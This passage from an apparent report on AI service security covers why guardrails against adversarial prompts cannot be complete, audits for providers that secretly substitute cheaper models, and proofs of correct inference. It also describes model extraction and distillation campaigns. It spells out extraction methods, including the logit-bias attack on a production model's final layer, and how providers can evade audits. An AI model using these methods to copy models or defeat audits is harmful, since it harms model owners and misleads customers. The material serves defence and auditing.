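Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of the NIST guide, argues that no such defence can ever be complete. In a NIST press release about the proof, which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument goes as follows:

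1. A policy forbids some set of prompts. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify T for one of them. A search program could then go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
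4. Apart from a part of fixed length, this program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits and yet outputs x, which contradicts T.

So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify. But these statements are about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail only needs to decide whether a prompt is forbidden. Consider a policy that bans every prompt containing the word "bomb". The banned set is infinite and the theorem applies to it, but a simple word search catches every prompt in it. The theorem therefore does not show that some harmful prompt will get past every guardrail. Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limit on prompt length, which uses the same statement T and has the same gap.

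A realistic policy is much harder to enforce than a ban on one word, because harmful intent depends on meaning and context. Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language support his practical conclusion better than the theorem does. The 2026 figures also support it, since persistent attackers still succeed against most of the models tested.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a result closer to the claim. The result concerns a guardrail that decides whether an agent may run a program. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. If danger is a non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can be both sound and complete, and no finite list of banned programs can be sound. A guardrail can still be sound if it also blocks some harmless programs, for example by permitting only a short list of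 approved commands.

Vassilev's proof does not provide a method for finding a successful attack, and he still recommends defending models by constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. An attacker needs 500 attempts on average for one success at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, compared with about 12 at 8.5%. But Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may be able to spread the cost of finding such a strategy over many victims.

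## Providers that serve a different model from the one sold

If the provider or a reseller is dishonest, the model the customer paid for may never process the request. The motive is usually cost. A smaller model needs less computing power, and so does a quantized one, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider might also redirect requests to another version of a model because the right one is overloaded, without intending to cheat. This still harms customers. A researcher, for example, may publish results about the wrong model.

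### What the customer is owed

Zhou and colleagues define a service as having integrity if its outputs stay within a small distance ε of those of the contracted model, run with its published settings, and the bill equals the published price of the tokens used. At $10 per million tokens, a request that uses 4,300 tokens should cost 4.3 cents.

The outputs in the first condition include a model's hidden reasoning, so a provider that makes the model reason for longer than necessary breaks that condition, even if the provider counts every token honestly.

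### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

The simplest audit is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family and developer. They answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could often make them give another name. The researchers also trained classifiers to identify a model from its writing. Earlier work had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one series with about 80%. But the accuracy of distinguishing a model from its quantized version was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

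Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many replies at once. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint, meaning one model on one company's interface, and to a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then counts the positions at which pairs of replies contain the same token, and computes:

distance = (average match within the trusted copy) + (average match within the endpoint) − 2 × (average match between them)

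Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the endpoint, but a reply from the trusted copy and one from the endpoint match at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the models were identical, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If hardly any shuffle gives a distance as large as 12, the two sources probably differ.

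In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, this test detected quantized and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models, whose parameters are public. The test flagged 11 endpoints: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than $1.

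Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could change the outputs. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares this and says no audited company saw the results before publication. The audit does not show how these companies serve models today.

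Because the hospital owns its diagnostic model, it can run such a test by keeping a copy, sending the provider ordinary scans and comparing the answers. If a substitute handles 10% of scans and gives a different diagnosis for 5% of those, one comparison in 200 will show a difference, so the hospital needs about 600 comparisons for a 95% chance of detecting the substitute. Comparing confidence values would probably reveal it much sooner, since two different models rarely give exactly the same probabilities. The clinics cannot make either comparison because they have no copy of the model.

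A dishonest provider can make the test harder to pass judgement with. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends only some requests to the cheaper model, so that the customer receives a mixture:

P_mixed = p · P_genuine + (1 − p) · P_cheap

As p approaches 1, the mixture becomes almost indistinguishable from the genuine model, but the provider saves less. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those, so audits should use prompts that look like normal traffic. Even without these tactics, the test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models in fewer than 20% of trials, often not much above the 5% expected by chance.

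Token probabilities give an auditor more information than text, but four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not return them. The probabilities also vary slightly with the hardware and software that run the model, so a test that requires exact agreement can produce wrong results.

### Resellers and shadow APIs

The Llama audit covered established companies and open models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a less regulated market, shadow APIs. The paper defines a shadow API as a service that resells access to models such as GPT-5 with the reseller's own credentials, bypasses the official provider's regional restrictions and does not document where it sends requests. Customers use these services because official access is expensive or unavailable in their country.

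The researchers searched the published code of conference papers for the addresses of shadow APIs, then searched GitHub for other projects that used them. They found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

They then audited three popular services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in total, with a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. It sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 endpoints, or 45.83%, the best match was not the advertised model. On another three, the right model was the best match but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. These are the 11 mismatches:

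| Sold as | Best match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |

Some of these cases look like straightforward fraud. GLM-4-9B is a small open model, and service A charged the full official price for GPT-5. But in four of the 11 cases the match was a larger or newer model than the one sold, which probably would not save the provider money. Sloppy routing or an error by the fingerprinting tool could also explain those cases. Zhang and colleagues say that a mismatch is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that it does not establish the operator's intent. They do not extend the result to the other 14 services.

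Tool errors alone are unlikely to account for all 11 mismatches. The researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that served a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three in 3% of tests. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions. The test from *Model Equality Testing* missed 18.67%, because it relies on differences between outputs and two models can produce similar ones.

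An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint check and still give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint on all three services but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, the resellers broke the first condition of service integrity without changing the model, because that condition also covers the published settings.

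The researchers also found no significant relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints.

### Why an honest provider can look dishonest

Two honest companies can run the same model and return noticeably different text. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, to about 94% and 6%. Providers also discourage repetition to different degrees, exclude unlikely words at different thresholds, and add their own system prompts, often without saying so. A test that compares a provider's endpoint with a single reference copy of the model may pick up these differences and wrongly report a substitution.

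Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often audits mistake an added system prompt for a different model. They compared five models with and without system prompts. The test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases, and a newer test based on the ranking of replies did so in 53%. Their own method ignores the text and records which software tool a model chooses when several would do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names. This choice depends mostly on the model's training, and the method's false-alarm rate was 7%.

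Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, accept that honest providers differ and look for a pattern that their settings do not explain. A change of settings affects all replies in a similar way, but a provider that substitutes 10% of the time produces a few replies that do not belong with the rest. The method needs the genuine model's parameters, and works as follows:

1. The auditor collects one reply to each of, say, 200 ordinary prompts, and uses a local copy of the model to calculate how surprising each token is.
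2. For each reply, the auditor computes z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), where sₜ is the surprise of token t, Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance.
3. The auditor finds the temperature at which the 200 values of z add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. The auditor counts the replies with z above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more than the genuine model would plausibly produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

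If a reply has a total surprise of 64, and the expected value under the model is 40 with a standard deviation of 6, then z is 4 and the reply counts as unusual. In one set of tests, the limit was seven unusual replies out of 200. A provider that substitutes 10% of the time would send about 20 replies from the other model, so eight of them would have to be unusual to exceed the limit.

The researchers, from TokenRhythm Technologies, tried this on 26 endpoints they had classified as honest. The false-alarm rate was below 1% on 23 of them and at most 6.9% on the other three. To measure detection, they mixed real replies from cheaper models into replies from the genuine one. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that detected the substitution when 10% of the replies came from a cheaper model instead of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Short replies were limited to 30 tokens and generated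 with fixed settings, while long ones could have up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

For Gemma-4-31B-it, the other open model tested, every detection rate was at least 89%. The audit was much worse at detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model being sold. Even with long replies from the developer's own platform, it caught this substitute at most 7% of the time when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. A provider could choose a close relative like this one to avoid detection, although a model of the same size may not save it much money.

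Making a test less likely to accuse honest providers can also make it less likely to catch dishonest ones. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated two earlier tests to tolerate the same range of settings, neither caught any of the main 10% substitutions in short replies. When they removed repetition penalties from the list of legitimate settings, their own method accused the model developer's endpoint in 26.9% of audits. In 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt.

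Someone also has to decide which differences are legitimate. Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed quantization as a substitution, whereas Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate configurations. Both positions are reasonable, and the question can't be settled statistically. The choice determines the value of ε in the formula, so a customer who cares about numerical precision needs to specify it in the contract.

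Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a cheap way to audit an endpoint. The auditor repeatedly asks it to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour, and compares the results with the official model's, because models differ in how often they pick each option. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, provided the auditor has already recorded the official model's choices. The method had high detection rates across 240 combinations of advertised and substitute models. For some models, however, a minor change of settings also produced a mismatch, and Miao and colleagues say that the test alone cannot identify the cause. It is therefore sensible to ask the provider for an explanation of a failed audit before accusing it of fraud.

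### A failure with no attacker

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of these requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a fault in the software that prepares models for Google's chips, could make the system discard the most probable next word.

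Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its own tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Some customers were affected much more than average, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

Zhou and colleagues' first condition does not mention intent, so service integrity failed if the outputs moved further than ε from those of the model as sold. But a threat needs an attacker, and here there was none, so it seems best to call the episode a failure of service integrity and leave it out of the list of attacks. Customers would find it hard to tell these bugs from deliberate model substitution, because both show up as worse answers on some requests. Better testing by the provider would have helped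 against the bugs, but it does nothing against a provider that cheats on purpose.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

All of these audits infer what a provider did from the answers it gave. The alternative is to make the provider prove that it did the right calculation. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check it.

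Suppose a customer asks a server to multiply these two matrices, written row by row:

A = [1 2; 3 4]  and  B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the server returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The customer picks a random vector s, say (2, 3), and compares A(Bs) with Cs:

1. Bs = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)
2. A(Bs) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)
3. Cs = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 51·3) = (104, 239)

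The second entries differ, so C is wrong. A correct product always passes. The check misses this error only if the second number in s is 0. In general, if the customer draws each number from a set of size N, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1/N, and k independent checks reduce that bound to 1/Nᵏ.

The check takes 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, while multiplying them by the ordinary method takes n³. In the 2 × 2 example, the check takes more multiplications (12) than the ordinary method (8), but for n = 1,000 it takes 3 million instead of 1 billion.

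*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used this check to speed up trusted hardware. At the time, a secure area of an Intel processor could run a network safely, but more slowly than an unprotected graphics processor. In Slalom, the graphics processor does the matrix multiplications, and the secure area checks each result and does the remaining steps itself. Those steps made up about 1.5% of the computation in one common image network.

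A finished model's parameters do not change, so Slalom can prepare part of the check in advance. For a layer that computes y = xW, the secure area picks a secret random vector s and stores Ws. It then only has to test whether y · s = x · (Ws). For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this test takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 16.8 million to compute the layer. The vector must stay secret because a server that knew s could construct a wrong answer that passes the test.

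Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images as the secure area could alone, or 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the inputs from the graphics processor. It works on whole numbers, so it rounds the model's parameters and inputs, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. Newer graphics processors can isolate a computation themselves, and Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most language model requests, so there is less need to split the work. With both approaches, the customer has to trust the hardware and its attestation.

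### Proofs and commitments

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover inference as well as training. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's parameters, then proves that it computed an answer with those parameters. This takes less computation than proving training, but still a lot. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image network. The later zkLLM system handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes less than 15 minutes per proof, according to Zhou and colleagues. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 proofs would still take 250 hours.

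A customer could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If the provider uses a different model for 10% of answers, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. This works only if the provider commits to all its answers before it learns which ones the customer will check. A proof that covers the choice of each word would also expose accidental errors, such as the bug that made Claude's servers discard the most probable word.

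TOPLOC takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires the verifier to have the model's parameters. With each reply, the provider publishes a short code derived from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the codes. Small changes in the activations change the code only slightly, so the method tolerates rounding differences between chips, which would completely change an ordinary cryptographic hash. It can still detect a different model, prompt or precision.

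*Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) offers a narrower guarantee with less overhead. It covers only decision trees, simple models that some hospitals use for diagnosis. Two cloud companies each do part of the computation on protected data and return a diagnosis code v along with the product w = A · v, where A is a number known only to the customer. If A is 7 and the correct code is 3, w should be 21. A server that changes the 3 to a 2 would also have to change the 21 to 14, which it cannot do reliably without knowing A. The guarantee fails if the two companies collude.

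Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose SUMMARK, a method for checking the identity of language models that show a summary of their reasoning. An independent auditor assigns each model a secret set of words, and a small add-on makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count them to check which model wrote a summary. SUMMARK reliably detected swaps between model families and sizes. But it verifies only the summary, so a provider could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. It also works only if the provider agrees to take part.

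### Closed models and hidden tokens

The owners of the best-known commercial models keep the parameters secret, which rules out several of these methods for ordinary customers.

| Method | What it can establish for a closed model | What it can establish about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies with a local copy | Nothing, unless the owner lets an auditor use the parameters | Nothing |
| Comparing a reseller with the official service | Whether the reseller's outputs differ from the official ones | Nothing |
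| Comparing a service with its own past replies | Whether the outputs have changed | Nothing |
| Slalom | That the matrix multiplications used the parameters held in the secure area | Nothing by itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed parameters produced the answer | The number of tokens, if the proof covers hidden ones |
| TOPLOC | The model's identity, but only to an auditor who has the parameters | Nothing about hidden tokens, unless the auditor can see them |
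| SUMMARK | Which registered model wrote the reasoning summary | Nothing |

A reseller of a closed model is easier to audit than the company that owns the model, because auditors can compare the reseller's replies with those from the official service. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's official interface as the reference for nine of its models and could tell all nine apart. Customers of the official service have no such reference. They can save old replies and look for changes, but this would miss a provider that had served a cheaper model from the start.

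Even a perfect proof shows only that an answer came from the model the provider committed to, not that this is the model it advertised. A provider could commit to a cheaper model on the first day and give a valid proof for every answer. Customers would also need evidence linking the commitment to the advertised model, such as a proof of the committed model's score on an independent test.

Billing is even harder to check. If the provider publishes how it divides text into tokens, a customer can count the visible tokens in a reply, but not the hidden ones, which often outnumber them by more than ten to one, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. Suppose the 4.3-cent request consisted of 300 visible tokens and 4,000 hidden ones. If the provider reported 20% more tokens than it used, the bill would rise to 5.16 cents, but the customer would see the same 300-token answer. Over a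 million such requests, the overcharge would be $8,600.

A system called CoIn addresses this problem by having the provider build a hash tree from fingerprints of all the tokens it claims to have generated. The tree produces one short code that fixes the whole list. An auditor can then check the number of tokens and test whether the hidden ones are relevant to the question and answer, which is meant to catch invented filler. The reported detection rate is up to 94.7%. The customer again depends on the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to build the tree.

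It is less clear how to catch a provider that makes its model reason for longer than necessary, because the tokens would be real, relevant and correctly counted. A proof could rule this out if it covered the model's settings and the random numbers used to choose each word. Otherwise, the provider could run the model several times and bill for the longest attempt. A flat price per answer would remove the incentive to pad the reasoning but create an incentive to cut it short, as the resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash may have done.

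## Customers who copy the model through its interface

A clinic with a paid account can copy a hospital's diagnostic model without breaking into the hospital's systems. It submits many scans, records the model's answers and uses them to build its own model. Researchers call this model extraction and usually class it as an attack on the model's confidentiality at inference time. Some attackers extract a model to practise adversarial examples on the copy, but this clinic wants to replace the paid service, so the hospital loses its fees.

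### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is the easiest kind of model to copy. It converts the score of a linear model into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β))

A model with d features has d weights in w and one constant β, so a copier has to find d + 1 unknown numbers. Tramèr and colleagues realised that the confidence values from commercial services were enough to find them, because each returned value p gives one linear equation:

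ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

Suppose the hospital also sells a simple model with two features, tumour size and the level of a blood marker, both measured on standardised scales. A customer who knows this needs three queries:

1. The input (0, 0) returns 62.25%, so β = ln(0.6225 / 0.3775) = 0.5.
2. The input (1, 0) returns 92.41%, so w₁ + β = 2.5 and w₁ = 2.
3. The input (0, 1) returns 37.75%, so w₂ + β = −0.5 and w₂ = −1.

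The customer can now calculate every other answer for free. Three random inputs would almost always work too. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages would hardly protect this model, because the customer would still get 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49.

Tramèr and colleagues tested extraction on models they had trained on public data in their own accounts. Every copy matched its original on all the inputs they tried.

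| Service | Type of model | Data set | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The BigML attacks targeted decision trees and did not involve solving equations. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, and the results determine the path to a prediction. The confidence value depends on the training examples that followed the same path, so it roughly identifies that path. The researchers changed their inputs step by step and used these values to map the tree. At BigML's prices, the largest attack would have cost between 40 cents and $20.

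Returning only the predicted label, without confidence values, slows copying but does not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues built copies from labels alone that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence values. Withholding these values also deprives honest customers of useful information. Doctors may want to know how certain a diagnosis is, and confidence values help auditors notice when a provider has substituted another model.

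### Recovering one layer of a production language model

Researchers later recovered the parameters of small neural networks, but their methods do not work on commercial language models, which are far larger and have more complex components. These models also take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the output instead. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers, g(p), by a matrix W. This gives a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary:

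z = W · g(p)

The number h is the model's width, which usually increases with its total size. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Llama 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its 32,000 scores are all combinations of the same 4,096 numbers.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, and W makes the third score equal to the sum of the other two. Two prompts might produce the scores (2, 3, 5) and (1, −1, 0). If another prompt produces (4, 0, 4), the attacker can write it as 0.8 × (2, 3, 5) + 2.4 × (1, −1, 0). Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the width is two.

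The rank of the collected outputs is the number of outputs that are not combinations of the others. It cannot exceed h, the model's width, and it almost always reaches h once the attacker has sent more than h varied prompts. Rounding errors obscure the rank in practice, so the researchers measured how much each independent direction contributes to the outputs and looked for a sudden drop. They tested six open models and, for five of them, found a width within one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they measured 757 instead of the official 768. They showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

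The same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G. W · G produces exactly the same scores as W if the internal numbers change to match, so the attacker cannot tell from the outputs which version the provider uses.

Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. But some returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers apply a logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full list. They tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the width they had found for each.

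| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage. They withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request and deleted the data.

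In Llama 7B, the final layer contains about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because the method depends on the last step being linear and the earlier steps are nonlinear. They know of no immediate practical harm from an attacker copying this layer. The attack matters mainly because many people had assumed that nobody could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model.

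The web post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) says the researchers notified providers in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible, since logit bias alone slowly reveals the scores. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

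### Imitating behaviour without the parameters

To stop paying the hospital, a clinic needs only a model that diagnoses ordinary scans as well as the hospital's does, not a copy of its parameters. Carlini and colleagues call this goal "accuracy" and contrast it with "fidelity", which means matching the original on every input, including those it gets wrong.

A customer can imitate a model by collecting its outputs and training another model on them. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitations of two commercial embedding models and puts the cost of such an attack below $300. Collecting the training data cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. Cohere's model was easier to imitate, probably because the copy started from a similar base model.

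The evidence is more mixed for language models. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which imitators mostly learned a model's style and seldom its knowledge or abilities. Training on a narrow task can have a much larger effect. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a large model's answers to school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a standard test rose from 43.59% to 73.39%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B's rose from 23.70% to 73.16%. Some of this gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because both were raw pretrained models tested without worked examples.

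*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (October 2026), a benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, compares six copying methods. Each method trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 queries. One method kept only the essential answer from each reply. Its copy scored 61.05% on general tests, close to the best result of 61.12%, but its writing was the least like the original's. A copy can therefore do the same work without sounding like the original, which makes it harder to recognise.

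The researchers also tried four of the methods with 100 and 10,000 queries, and accuracy with 10,000 was never more than 0.6 percentage points higher than with 100. This is weak evidence about commercial copying, because general tests can miss a gain in one skill and real campaigns have been much larger.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and the US government describe

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the campaigns also violated its terms of service.

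| Company | Exchanges | What the queries targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. In some of its prompts, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half its queries to the new model within 24 hours.

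The companies reached Claude through resellers, much like the customers of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells Claude and uses the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

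Similar accusations had circulated for some time. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US government made its own accusation in April 2026. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by companies based in China.

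Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises an advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies that issued it believe the Chinese government probably knew about this. They also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

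### How much distillation explains

Anthropic and the agencies accept distillation itself but object to secretly copying a competitor's restricted abilities on a large scale. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The advisory also describes it as "legitimate and useful", according to *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026). Anthropic adds that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, which would extend the harm beyond lost income.

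Chinese officials reject the accusation. *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a CNN report carried by WHDH, quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson in Washington calling the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. The foreign ministry attributed that progress to self-reliance.

Sources also disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. The advisory calls it "the critical core" of their model development. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies believe that it has let Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones while reducing the cost of research and computing power. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, which leaves room for other causes, such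 as the companies' own research.

The published numbers measure how much text the companies collected, so they can't show how much worse the companies' models would have been without it. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, as Diao and colleagues did on a small scale, but only the companies could do that for their own models. Better defences might provide indirect evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. If he is right, the companies that rely most on distillation should fall behind when providers block it.

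### Detecting a copier

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing, distinguishes defences that detect copying from those that prevent it or make it less effective. Detection protects a model only if somebody acts on it.

A single query seldom reveals that a customer is copying the model, so detectors examine many queries together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that converts a batch of 1,500 queries into embeddings and compares them with a provider's normal traffic. It uses the same kind of distance as *Model Equality Testing*, but applies it to queries instead of answers. Averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged 0.3% of normal batches and 100% of batches containing only attack queries. It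 flagged 93.7% of batches when 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when 5% did.

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a provider that checked one batch from each of a million honest customers would get about 3,000 false alarms. Copiers can also spread their queries across many accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, less than half of one batch. A provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment methods and synchronised timing, or look for the attack in the combined traffic of many customers.

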